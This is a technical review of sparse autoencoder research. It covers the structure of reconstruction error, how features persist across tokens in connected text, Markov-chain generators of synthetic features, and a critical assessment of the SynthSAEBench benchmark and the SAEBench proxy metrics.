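The error left by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is unlikely to be only isotropic noise. Engels and colleagues split the error from an SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60 into linear and nonlinear parts, then trained a new SAE on each. The new SAEs explained about 46% of the variance of the linear part and 41% of the nonlinear part. If they were the same size as the original, choosing 60 of 16,384 random directions would capture only about a fifth of the variance of isotropic Gaussian noise in Gemma-2-9B's 3,584 dimensions.

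Better encoding hardly reduced the Gemma SAE's error, though it should reduce the mistakes the SAE itself makes. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary and L0 fixed and searched for better latents on each token. Total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear part stayed almost the same. On the noiseless planted data in *Beyond SAEs*, by contrast, recomputing the magnitudes removed more than half of a TopK SAE's unexplained variance. The two methods differ, and the planted-data SAE had nearly correct directions, which may not be true of the Gemma SAE. Even so, poor encoding seems to cause a much larger share of the error on that planted data than on real activations.

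### Replacing activations with reconstructions

Another way to study the error is to measure how much it disturbs the language model. In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2 Small's activations with their SAE reconstructions and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length. He called the errors pathological because the reconstructions raised the loss, and the KL divergence between the model's original and new predictions, by about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random changes did.

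The comparison depends on the distribution of the random changes. Gurnee's changes were isotropic, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that GPT-2 is much less sensitive to isotropic changes than to random changes with the same covariance as real activations.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated Gurnee's experiment with better baselines. Heimersheim and Mendel had moved each activation towards a random one, which also subtracts part of the original activation and makes the change more disruptive. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, either real or random with the same covariance. On about two million tokens, they confirmed Gurnee's result for isotropic changes, but most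 of the gap between SAE errors and random changes disappeared with the new baselines. The two had nearly the same effect at layer 6 but still differed at other layers.

SAE errors thus lie mainly in directions in which activations vary and to which the model is sensitive. Errors from missing features would lie in these directions, but so would Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the activations. The size test can distinguish the two because Gaussian noise has an expected $R^2$ of zero whatever its covariance.

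Heimersheim and Mendel also found that GPT-2 tolerates small disturbances around real activations. In their examples, its predictions hardly changed until they had rotated an activation by about 40 degrees in a random direction. Random activations lacked this plateau, and *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* found none around activations assembled from SAE latents either. The plateaus might mean that the model suppresses interference, which would let it tolerate some random noise as well. Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledge that GPT-2 may instead just behave oddly on activations it never normally produces.

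### Noise models that fit the measurements

Curved features could also cause the nonlinear error. Suppose a feature's values lie on a circle, as the months do, but vary continuously. If an SAE covers the circle with eight evenly spaced latents, one active at a time, it misses about 5% of the circle's variance. A linear regression predicts only 5% of that error, because the error changes direction between each latent and the next. With 16 latents, the SAE misses only 1.3% of the variance. The error falls more slowly on surfaces with more dimensions. On a ten-dimensional surface, doubling the number of latents would remove only about 13% of the error, so the error could appear to have stopped falling.

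The table compares the candidates with what Engels and colleagues measured.

| Source of error | Can a linear regression predict its size? | What happens as the SAE grows? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian noise | no | falls very slowly |
| Gaussian noise with the activations' covariance | no | falls slowly |
| Gaussian noise scaled to the activation's length | yes, but the length alone predicts it as well | falls very slowly |
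| Rare features with random directions | hardly | falls as the SAE learns them |
| Rare features with a shared component | yes | falls as the SAE learns them |
| Curved features | only if the regression can tell when they are present | falls, slowly if they have many dimensions |
| Measured in language models | yes, much better than from the length alone | linear part falls, nonlinear part stays roughly constant in middle layers |

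No single source matches the last row. Rare features with a shared component could produce the linear part, and curved features or some Gaussian noise could produce the rest. The noise in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* comes closer than ordinary Gaussian noise because its size varies between samples, but only with their length.

### Recovery under noise

Theory suggests that moderate noise shouldn't prevent recovery. Gribonval and colleagues prove that sparse coding very probably has a local minimum near the true dictionary, even with noise and outliers. In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) prove that under general conditions the dictionary giving the sparsest codes is unique up to an error proportional to the noise. This holds even if the experimenter overestimates the dictionary's size. Neither proof guarantees that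 training an SAE will find this dictionary.

The interference formula also suggests that isotropic noise would make the benchmark only slightly harder. Interference already disturbs the reading along each planted direction by about 0.95. Isotropic noise that made up 20% of the total variance would raise the disturbance to about 1.06, because the noise spreads over all 768 dimensions. Increasing the number of active features from 34 to about 43 would have the same effect. Noise concentrated in a few directions could do more damage to the features near them.

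Experiments on SAEs have mostly varied interference instead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso let the planted directions overlap slightly in one version of the five-feature test from *Sparse but Wrong*. An SAE with too low an L0 still mixed correlated features, and the results were somewhat less clean. The overlap made the task harder, so they had to raise L0 from 1.8 to 1.9 to keep the SAE from breaking down completely.

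The tests with random noise come from other methods. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) reports that noise barely lowered its own method's MCC but sharply lowered the base model's. *Multi-Dictionary Learning for Low Rank Sparse Coding* (2025) planted dictionaries, added noise at signal-to-noise ratios of 30 and 2, and compared each reconstruction with both the noisy data and the clean signal. At the higher noise level, one of the older methods fitted the noisy data better than the clean signal once it could use many coefficients, so it was probably using some of them to fit noise. An SAE with too high an L0 might also fit noise, which would raise its explained variance.

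## Order in time: independent samples versus connected text

The standard generator also leaves out order. Shuffling the samples that Korznikov and colleagues generated, for example, would change nothing. In real text, neighboring tokens are related. If one token comes from a recipe for lentil soup, the next almost certainly does too, and it is in the same language and probably the same sentence. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark includes correlation, but only between features within one sample.

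### How activations change along a text

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured how activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B change along ordinary text. To estimate how many dimensions the activations need at position $t$, they compared different documents at that position. They rescaled every activation to length one and computed

$$d_{\text{eff}}(t) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[(x_t \cdot x'_t)^2\big]}$$

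where $x_t$ and $x'_t$ come from two different documents. If the activations spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, this effective rank equals $k$. It rose steadily along the text. When Lubana and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each document, it stayed nearly constant.

Effective rank counts the directions in use across all documents, not the features active on one token, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that later activations contain more concepts. Suppose every token has exactly 20 active features. Near the start of a document, these might come from a few hundred features for titles and opening phrases, and later from many thousands. The effective rank would rise while L0 stayed at 20. The formula also doesn't subtract the average activation. If one direction holds half of the squared length in every document, the effective rank can't exceed 4. If that share falls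 to 30%, the limit rises to 11. A shared component that fades along the text would therefore look like a growing number of concepts.

Lubana and colleagues also compared each activation with those 5 to 20 tokens earlier and found that the cosine similarities depended on position in the text as well as on the distance between tokens. If a generator's features switched on and off at fixed rates, starting from their long-run frequencies, the similarities would depend only on distance.

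They report that 500 earlier tokens explain up to 80% of an activation's variance, measured by projecting each activation onto the subspace that the earlier activations span. This projection is fitted to the current activation, so it doesn't show that earlier tokens predict it. Even a random 500-dimensional subspace would hold 22% of the variance of evenly spread data in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. In the 768 dimensions of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, it would hold about 65%, although the samples there are independent. Real activations favour some directions, so 500 tokens of unrelated text would probably explain more than 22%.

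Another of their results suggests a lower figure. They trained an attention module to rebuild each Gemma activation from a weighted combination of earlier ones, and it explained 29% to 40% of the variance. The module also used the current activation to choose its weights, so even 40% may overstate how much of the variance the earlier tokens predict.

### What follows from a loss that is a sum over tokens

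Lubana and colleagues argue that SAEs are a poor match for such data because their training objective assumes independence over time. The loss adds up one term per token:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2 + \lambda R(f_t) \Big)$$

Here $f_t$ is the SAE's code for token $t$, meaning the values of all its latents, and $R$ is the sparsity penalty. In Bayesian terms, minimizing this loss means finding the most probable codes given the data, where the penalty expresses a prior belief about the codes:

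$$P(f_1, \dots, f_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(f_t)}$$

The exponent in the prior is a sum over positions, so the prior is a product of one factor per position, which makes the codes at different positions independent. Every factor has the same form, so the codes, including their sparsity, also have the same distribution at every position.

The algebra is correct for an L1 penalty, but it describes the prior, not the codes a trained SAE produces. The average temperature over a year is also a sum over days, and it is correct even though warm days come in runs. An SAE computes each code from the current activation, so similar neighbouring activations will tend to have similar codes. Lubana and colleagues' own measurements partly show this. They split the activations along a story into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the codes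 of ordinary SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow part and 0.54 with the fast part. Ordinary SAEs favour fast-changing information but retain some of the slow part.

Of the SAE types that the proof covers, only TopK uses the same number of latents at every position. BatchTopK fixes the average over a batch, which the proof treats as one whole text. Fixing the average makes the codes depend on each other. If two tokens must have 40 active latents in total and the first has 25, the second must have 15. The proof avoids this dependence by replacing the fixed total with a penalty. After training, BatchTopK SAEs usually apply a fixed threshold instead, which lets the number of active latents vary from token to token.

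Lubana and colleagues also prove that if an SAE has fewer active latents than the data have dimensions around some point, accurate reconstruction forces it to use different latents for nearby activations. This could break up a smooth structure such as the days of the week. The proof doesn't depend on token order, so an SAE would have the same limitation on shuffled tokens.

### When order can affect a standard SAE

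Most standard SAEs never encounter connected text in training, because experimenters shuffle the tokens first. Let $\ell(x)$ be the loss on one activation and $p_t(x)$ the distribution of activations at position $t$. The expected loss per token is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(x_t)\right] = \int \ell(x)\, \bar{p}(x)\, dx, \qquad \bar{p}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(x)$$

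The right-hand side depends only on the pooled distribution $\bar{p}$, which mixes all positions together, and not on how one activation depends on the previous one. Two sources with the same pooled distribution therefore have the same ideal SAE, even if one produces connected text and the other independent samples. For BatchTopK, this holds only if batches are shuffled, because which latents stay active for a token depends on the other tokens in its batch.

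To test standard SAEs, then, a generator needs the right pooled distribution but doesn't need to reproduce order. Order can still affect that distribution. Suppose tokens early in a text have 10 active features and later ones have 30. The number of active features then varies widely across the pooled samples. A TopK SAE with $k = 20$ would have more active latents than it needs on the early tokens and too few on the later ones, and in *Sparse but Wrong*, having too few active latents caused the mixing of correlated features. A designer can reproduce this variation without generating sequences, by varying the number of active features from sample to sample. But it is unclear how much variation would be realistic, since the rise in effective rank doesn't show that L0 rises.

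Order also matters when data are limited, because neighbouring tokens carry some of the same information. Testing any method that uses earlier tokens requires ordered data.

### A Markov chain for each feature

The simplest way to add order is to give every feature a memory of one step. In a two-state Markov chain, the indicator $z_{i,t}$ is no longer a fresh coin toss, because the probability that feature $i$ is on depends on whether it was on at the previous token. A silent feature switches on with probability $a$, and an active one switches off with probability $b$. Then

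$$p = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad \text{average run} = \frac{1}{b}, \qquad \text{corr}(z_{i,t}, z_{i,t+\tau}) = (1 - a - b)^{\tau}$$

where $p$ is the firing probability. The designer chooses $p$ and the average run length, and these fix $a$ and $b$.

If a feature fires on 1% of tokens, in runs of 10 on average, its exit probability $b$ is 0.1. Its entry probability must then be $a = 0.1 \times 0.01 / 0.99$, or about 0.001, so the silent gaps last 990 tokens on average. The correlation between firing on one token and firing on the next is $1 - 0.001 - 0.1$, or about 0.90. It falls to 0.34 after ten tokens and to 0.005 after 50. Redrawing the magnitude at every token lowers the correlation between neighbouring feature strengths only slightly, to 0.88 with the benchmark's typical mean of 4.5 and standard deviation of 0.6.

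If the chain starts with its long-run frequency, the feature fires with probability 1% at every position. When all features have independent chains, each sample taken on its own has the same distribution as one from the standard generator. An experimenter could therefore train the same SAE on both versions and attribute any difference to order alone. If all features start inactive instead, the firing probability grows along the text as $p\,(1 - (1-a-b)^t)$. It reaches 66% of its final value after ten tokens and over 99% after 50, so the generator's L0 rises with position.

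The chain also shows how much information repetition costs. A million tokens contain about 10,000 firings of this feature, as many as with independent draws, but in only about 1,000 separate runs. For estimating how often the feature fires, correlated tokens are worth less by a factor of

$$\frac{1 + 0.90}{1 - 0.90} \approx 19$$

so the million tokens are worth about 53,000 independent ones. For learning the feature's direction, the loss depends on the other features. If they change at every token, each firing in a run comes with different interference and adds something new. If they also stay on for many tokens, the samples in a run are nearly copies.

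This difference matters most for rare features. If the 1,200 firings of a rare latent in Song and colleagues' training data occurred in runs of ten, they would come from only 120 passages. A generator with independent samples would instead give the SAE 1,200 unrelated examples, which would probably make such features look easier to learn than they are.

### How long features persist in language models

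Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured persistence for individual latents. They took ordinary BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, trained on shuffled tokens from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. For a latent with direction $d$, they compared how far activations point along $d$ at a token where the latent fires and $\tau$ tokens later:

$$R(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[d \cdot x_{t+\tau} \mid \text{fires at } t] - \mathbb{E}[d \cdot x]}{\mathbb{E}[d \cdot x_t \mid \text{fires at } t] - \mathbb{E}[d \cdot x]}$$

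A value of 1 means the signal is as strong as when the latent fired, and 0 means it has returned to its average. The control text joins sentences from different documents. This keeps the order within each sentence and removes only the continuity of the document, so it is a better control than shuffling single tokens.

In natural documents, the median persistence fell roughly as a power law, $\tau^{-0.32}$, and was still clearly above zero after 512 tokens. With mixed sentences it fell faster, with a decay exponent between 0.87 and 0.92, and reached about zero well before 512 tokens. Much of the long-range persistence must therefore come from the document. However, this doesn't show that the same feature stays on, because if related features have similar directions, a later token about the same topic can raise the reading along $d$ through a different feature.

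If a latent detects its feature perfectly and the other features are independent of it, the Markov generator has $R(\tau) = (1-a-b)^{\tau}$. For a rough comparison, the table gives persistence relative to its value after one token, using 0.9 as the exponent for mixed sentences.

| Tokens later | Natural documents | Mixed sentences | Markov chain, runs of 10 | The same chain within a topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
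| 10 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The single chain is reasonable over ten tokens, but over a hundred its dependence on earlier tokens fades far too much. Giving different features different run lengths wouldn't fix this. Each feature's curve would still decay exponentially, and the slower curves would stay above the faster ones at every distance. The same middling feature would therefore be the median at every distance, so the median curve would also be exponential.

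A better model gives each feature two timescales. In the last column, a slow chain switches a topic on for 5% of tokens, in stretches averaging 500 tokens. Within the topic, the feature fires a fifth of the time, in runs of about 10 tokens. Its overall firing probability is still 1%, but its persistence comes much closer to the measured curve. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) generates artificial text in a related way, using a small network of hidden variables that update at different rates to produce dependencies at several timescales.

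Topics create correlations within each sample as well as order across samples. If two features depend on the same topic, each fires on 20% of the tokens where the other fires, compared with 1% if they were independent. This correlation changes the pooled distribution and therefore the ideal solution of a standard SAE. A generator that draws samples independently could reproduce this effect only if its designer added the same correlations by hand.

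Luo and colleagues also tested whether past latents could improve an SAE's reconstruction. They let each latent that had fired on the previous token add its own direction to the reconstruction, scaled by a weight fitted for that latent. On Pythia-160M, this reduced squared error by 0.89% for a BatchTopK SAE and 0.61% for a Matryoshka SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, the reduction was about 0.4% for both. Past latents from the mixed sentences gave no improvement. The gain is real but very small, presumably because the current activation already contains most of what the model has kept from earlier tokens. A more flexible correction might reduce the error further.

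### SAEs that use neighbouring tokens

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model of language in which high-level variables, such as the subject of a text, stay nearly constant throughout, while low-level variables, such as parts of speech, change from token to token. The high-level variables alone should approximately reconstruct an activation, and the low-level ones supply the rest. The SAE reserves 20% of its latents for the high-level variables. It trains on pairs of adjacent tokens, with an extra loss term that is lower when a token's high-level code is more similar to the previous token's than to codes from elsewhere in the batch. This term would provide no useful signal on data from the standard generator, where neighbouring samples are independent.

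In tests on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the latents divided as intended. The high-level latents were better for identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from, while the low-level latents retained information about parts of speech. Reconstruction was about as good as for ordinary SAEs. The high-level latents also changed more smoothly, but the extra loss term rewards that. Identifying the question is also close to what the SAE was trained to do, so the result for subjects is more convincing.

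Luo and colleagues found a weaker separation when they trained Temporal SAEs themselves. The two groups of latents didn't differ clearly in measured persistence, and on Pythia-160M the supposedly slow group changed less smoothly than the fast one. Their own Persistent SAE has no fixed groups. Each latent keeps a running state

$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + (1 - \lambda)\, a_t$$

where $a_t$ is its activation at the current token, and the decoder reads $h_t$. Training chooses a separate $\lambda$ for every latent, between 0 and 0.999.

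$\lambda$ is the fraction of its state that a latent keeps from one token to the next, not a measure of how long a feature stays on. In the Markov generator, an SAE that correctly detects every feature reconstructs best with $\lambda = 0$, even though neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 0.90. Any memory would make the state too weak at the start of a run and leave a false signal after its end. Memory helps only when the current activation gives a poor reading, or when the limit on active latents prevents the SAE from representing every feature at every token. The values learned on Pythia-160M fit this explanation. The median $\lambda$ was about 0.13, although the signal along a typical latent's direction can last for hundreds of tokens. Latents with higher $\lambda$ also persisted longer by the separate measure $R(\tau)$, so the ranking is still informative.

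Slow latents also tracked a text's subject well. On Gemma-2-2B, a linear classifier that used only the slowest 0.5% of latents scored an AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, against 0.54 for a random 0.5%. But some of this information is available without a new SAE. Luo and colleagues took an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and averaged its latents over time with $\lambda = 0.9$. With all latents available, the classifier scored 0.91 on these averages and 0.83 on the Persistent SAE. The averaged latents reconstructed activations poorly, explaining at most 33% of the variance instead of 73%. Still, the classifier's score shows that an SAE trained on shuffled tokens can hold a good deal of information about context, if the experimenter reads its latents over more than one token.

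Neither paper tests its method on planted sequences, so neither shows whether the slow latents match true slow features. The Markov generator with topics would allow such a test, because the experimenter knows both the directions and the run lengths. *Crosscoding Through Time* does include synthetic sequences. Its benchmark, TempBench, tests temporal crosscoders, relatives of SAEs that learn features across several positions in a text. The crosscoders beat ordinary methods and other temporal methods in both synthetic settings, but in only two of the four real-world ones.

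## A benchmark that combines frequency, correlation, hierarchy and superposition

Most planted-feature tests vary one or two properties of the data at a time. SynthSAEBench-16k, the standard configuration of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, combines several in one fixed generator. Anyone can download the generator, so different groups can train SAEs on the same planted features.

### The standard configuration

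| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Size | 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions |
| Directions | random, then pushed slightly apart |
| Firing probabilities | Zipf's law with exponent 0.5, from 0.4 down to 0.0005 |
| Active features | about 34 per sample |
| Average magnitude | 5.0 for the most frequent feature, falling to 4.0 for the rarest |
| Hierarchy | 128 trees covering 10,880 features, with four mutually exclusive children per parent and three levels below the root |
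| Correlation | 25 hidden topics with a scale of 0.1 |
| Constant vector | length 0.5 |
| Recommended SAE | 4,096 latents, trained on 200 million samples |

Training one SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end GPU.

The trees shape the data more than this list suggests. If the generator rescales Zipf's law linearly to fit the two stated limits, an average sample consists of about eight paths through the trees, each starting at a root, plus four or five features from outside the trees. Almost nine in ten of these paths have one active feature on each of the four levels. That makes 35 active features per sample, 25 or 26 of them among the 4,096 most frequent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give about 34 and 25 in the benchmark's documentation, so this estimate is probably close.

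The samples have an average length of 28 with a standard deviation of 5, which matches layer 10 of Pythia-160M. The matching average is weak evidence about the features, because many other settings would produce it. For example, a hundred active features with magnitudes of 2.8 would also give an average of 28, but with much more interference. The standard deviation is slightly better evidence, because independent firing would give only about 2.6, and the paths raise it to about 4.5. But anything that makes features fire in groups would have a similar effect.

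### How well SAEs do

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random starts each. The table shows results at an L0 of 25, which is the true L0 for the 4,096 most frequent features. It also shows F1 at an L0 of 20, where some types do better.

| SAE type | F1 at L0 25 | F1 at L0 20 | MCC at L0 25 | Explained variance at L0 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
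| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| L1 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

Matryoshka SAEs detected features best but had nearly the worst reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs showed the opposite pattern, and about a sixth of their latents had the same best-matching feature as another latent. At an L0 of 20, BatchTopK SAEs had a slightly higher MCC than Matryoshka SAEs (0.753 against 0.746). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the decline of Matryoshka SAEs at low L0 to latents that almost never fire.

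A higher L0 raised recall (the share of a feature's firings that its latent catches) and lowered precision (the share of the latent's firings that are correct). For BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, the loss of precision outweighed the gain in recall even between an L0 of 20 and 25. According to the documentation, this happens because absorption lowers the number of active latents the SAE needs, so the SAE uses the rest for something else.

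For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a supervised logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes had an average F1 of 0.974. Each probe reads the activation along one direction and applies a threshold, as a single latent in an ordinary SAE encoder does. The encoder could therefore have scored 0.974, but the SAEs fell short because training without labels didn't find those directions.

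### Agreement with findings from language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five findings about SAEs on language models that also appear on the benchmark, and conclude that performance on it transfers to real SAEs. Three of the five would probably appear on almost any generator that is hard enough for SAEs to make mistakes:

- Supervised probes detect features better than SAE latents do. The probes learn from the correct answers, and the experimenters also tuned each probe's threshold for F1.
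- Raising L0 trades precision for recall. Most detectors behave this way when they fire more often.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally well. After training, a BatchTopK SAE usually applies a fixed threshold, which makes it nearly a JumpReLU SAE. The experimenters had also adjusted JumpReLU's training settings to suit the synthetic data.

On SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs score well despite poor reconstruction, and Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but score poorly. The synthetic benchmark shows both patterns, but two of its settings make them likely.

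One is the width of the SAE. An SAE that detected the 4,096 most frequent features perfectly, used their exact directions and ignored the rest would capture about 25 of the 34 firings, or roughly three quarters of the variance. All five types explained more than that, so their latents must have picked up parts of features that have no latent of their own. At this width, an SAE can explain more than three quarters of the variance only by departing somewhat from the planted directions, so the test has a built-in conflict between reconstruction and recovery.

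The other is the shape of the trees, which have 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 features on their four levels. The Matryoshka SAEs have nested portions of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. The smallest portion therefore has one latent for every root, and the roots are also the most frequent features. Only this first portion matches exactly, since the second has to cover the roots as well as the level below. The match is still a considerable advantage, and none of the paper's ablations removes it. Even the version with deeper trees keeps 128 roots. The published results therefore don't show whether Matryoshka SAEs would lead without it.

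The ablations show that the broad pattern holds when magnitudes, correlations, firing rates and tree depth change, so the designers probably didn't obtain the five findings by careful tuning. This also means that we can't use the findings to judge which settings are realistic, because the same pattern appears in all of them.

### The lower-bound argument

The benchmark's designers don't rest their case on realism alone. They call it a lower-bound test, in which SAEs that fail "have little hope on real LLMs". Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

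1. In the benchmark, every feature is a linear direction that fires sparsely.
2. SAEs are built for exactly this kind of data.
3. Activations in a language model fit this description at best equally well.
4. An SAE design that fails on the benchmark should therefore fail on a language model too.

The benchmark does at least show that SAEs can do badly when every feature is linear. When SAEs do badly on a language model, their defenders can reply that the model's features may not be linear, but non-linear features aren't needed to explain the failure.

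The fourth step also assumes that the benchmark is no harder than a language model in any other respect that affects SAEs.

Feature overlap is the easiest aspect of the benchmark's realism to check. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write in an appendix that their features overlap substantially more than trillions of features would at the width of a modern language model. Even with ten trillion random directions in 6,000 dimensions, each direction's cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour would average below 0.1, compared with 0.15 in the benchmark. By their account, the benchmark is harder in this respect than a large model with random directions. But a language model's directions are probably not random, and its related features may overlap far more than any pair in the benchmark.

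The hierarchy may also be too hard. If the estimate of eight paths per sample is right, a feature on the two middle levels almost always fires together with exactly one of its four children. An SAE can then drop the parent's latent entirely and use four latents that each combine the parent with one child, which is the extreme form of absorption. In language, a general concept often appears without any of its specific ones. For example, a text may mention a dog without giving the breed. Such cases force an SAE to keep a latent for "dog", but the benchmark has very few of them outside the roots. An SAE design that shows heavy absorption on this benchmark might therefore show less on real text.

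The SAE's most obvious handicap is that it has only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. In a discussion of *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), a blog post from the benchmark's developers, its author reports training a decoder of this width on the true feature strengths. Even with perfect detection, its MCC was only about 0.87, so Matryoshka's 0.79 is much closer to the practical limit than to 1. Hedging explains part of this limit. About 1,700 of the 4,096 most frequent features have four children without latents. If each child fires a quarter of the times its parent does, the parent's learned direction has a cosine of only about 0.9 with the planted one.

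Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that they want researchers to solve this problem, since real SAEs are also too narrow. A useful design has to recover features cleanly even when it can't represent them all. This is a good reason to test SAEs that are too narrow, but it doesn't show that the benchmark's omitted features account for a realistic share of firings. They produce more than a quarter of the total. If the features omitted by a real SAE are mostly very rare, they could produce a much smaller share, and the SAE would benefit less from mixing them into its latents.

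The benchmark's omissions mostly support the argument. It has no signed dense directions, random noise, clusters of similar directions or features rarer than one in 2,000, and each of these would probably make recovery harder. But they may not affect all designs equally. L1 SAEs have the lowest MCC in the table, yet they were more consistent than TopK SAEs in Delisle and Tan's comparison on real activations. This suggests that a design can do badly on the benchmark but work well with something the benchmark leaves out.

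The missing premise is therefore doubtful for overlap, hierarchy and width, and failure on the standard configuration alone is weak grounds for rejecting a design. The argument would be much stronger if the design also failed on easier versions of the generator, with more dimensions, no trees and a latent for every feature, because that failure would be hard to attribute to the test.

### What happens when a design passes

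Passing a lower-bound test doesn't guarantee that a design will work outside the benchmark, and some designs already score well on this one. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude repeatedly proposed changes to an SAE, trained it on the benchmark and wrote up the results. In about two days, with occasional human suggestions, Claude raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One change came from LISTA, a 2010 dictionary-learning method in which the encoder refines its first estimate over a few steps. Using more than three steps improved reconstruction but made the latents track the planted features less well. A commenter's agents reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different method, which switches off active latents that contribute too little to the reconstruction. This exceeds the supervised probes' 0.974, so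 the probes' score isn't an upper limit.

The improvements have so far been hard to confirm on language models. The LISTA encoder seemed to break at the step size that worked on the benchmark, and with smaller steps SAEBench was too noisy to show any benefit. The post's author suspects that part of the success came from overfitting to this one synthetic model, and plans a set of generators with different properties. That would help, particularly if researchers kept some generators hidden while developing a design.

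### Using the benchmark to check other metrics

The benchmark can also test the proxy measures that researchers use on language models. In his audit of SAEBench, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the standard configuration, covering the same five types at seven L0 values, and built synthetic versions of three proxies:

- Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few latents. The synthetic version asks whether a given planted feature, or a combination such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098", is firing.
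- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents most important for detecting one class and checks that the detectors for related classes still work. Here the classes are four sibling features from a tree.
- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) trains a classifier on data in which two features always occur together, then tries to remove its reliance on the wrong one by switching off latents.

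He then computed the rank correlation between each proxy and the SAEs' true MCC. He treated the 4,096 most frequent features as those an SAE covers and used the rest as a control, since a good proxy shouldn't depend on features the SAE doesn't cover. The three columns use 1, 4 and 16 latents for probing, and 10, 100 and 500 for TPP and SCR.

| Proxy and features tested | Few latents | More | Most |
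|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, covered features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of covered and uncovered | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Sparse probing, uncovered features (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP, covered features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, uncovered features (control) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, covered features | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best, but with 16 latents nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single covered features, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP tracked the features outside the SAE better than those inside it. SCR reversed direction as the number of latents grew. Even with 10 latents, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than an artificial SAE with the exact directions and firings of the 4,096 most frequent features.

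This last result depends least on the generator's realism, because a quality measure should not rank imperfect SAEs above a perfect one on any data. TPP and SCR are also the two measures on which SAEs got worse as they trained on a language model, so Chanin also has evidence against them from outside the benchmark.

The favourable result for sparse probing depends more on the generator. The probing tasks test for planted features or simple combinations of them, and nobody knows whether human concepts such as "doctor" relate to a language model's features so simply. Sparse probing also does not use the decoder. On a real Gemma SAE, shuffling all the decoder's directions changed the probing score only from 0.858 to 0.857. The score can track MCC, which measures those directions, only because trained encoders and decoders usually improve together.

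The correlations also changed when Chanin altered the generator. When he raised firing rates by half, or made magnitudes 2.5 times as variable, sparse probing's correlation on uncovered features rose from 0.23 to about 0.7. Among trained SAEs, the correlation for SCR with 10 latents ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. These figures are rough because each altered version had only five trained SAEs, but they give little reason to expect the standard configuration's correlations to hold on a language model.

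The reasoning here is also circular. Part of the evidence that the benchmark resembles a language model is that Matryoshka SAEs do well on both it and SAEBench. The audit then uses the benchmark to judge SAEBench, and finds that two of SAEBench's measures are unreliable. The more Matryoshka SAEs' good results on SAEBench depend on those two measures, the more the audit weakens the evidence for the benchmark it uses.

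### Why recovery figures from different generators don't compare

Korznikov and colleagues report recovery of 7% to 9% for three types of SAE, and Chanin reports values from 0.56 to 0.79. Shi and colleagues point out that these figures come from different generators, architectures and matching rules, and so don't estimate a common recovery rate. The difference therefore doesn't show that the second group of SAEs found several times as many features.

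The two figures have different denominators. Korznikov and colleagues report a share of all planted features, whereas Chanin's MCC covers only 4,096 matched pairs and leaves out the other 12,288 planted features. A perfect SAE of width 4,096 would therefore score an MCC of 1 while recovering only 25% of the benchmark's features.

Readers also can't rely on a metric's name to tell what it measures. In *Beyond SAEs*, the TopK SAEs with an average cosine of 0.23 with the planted directions scored only 0.05 on what the paper calls MCC, which is a different quantity.

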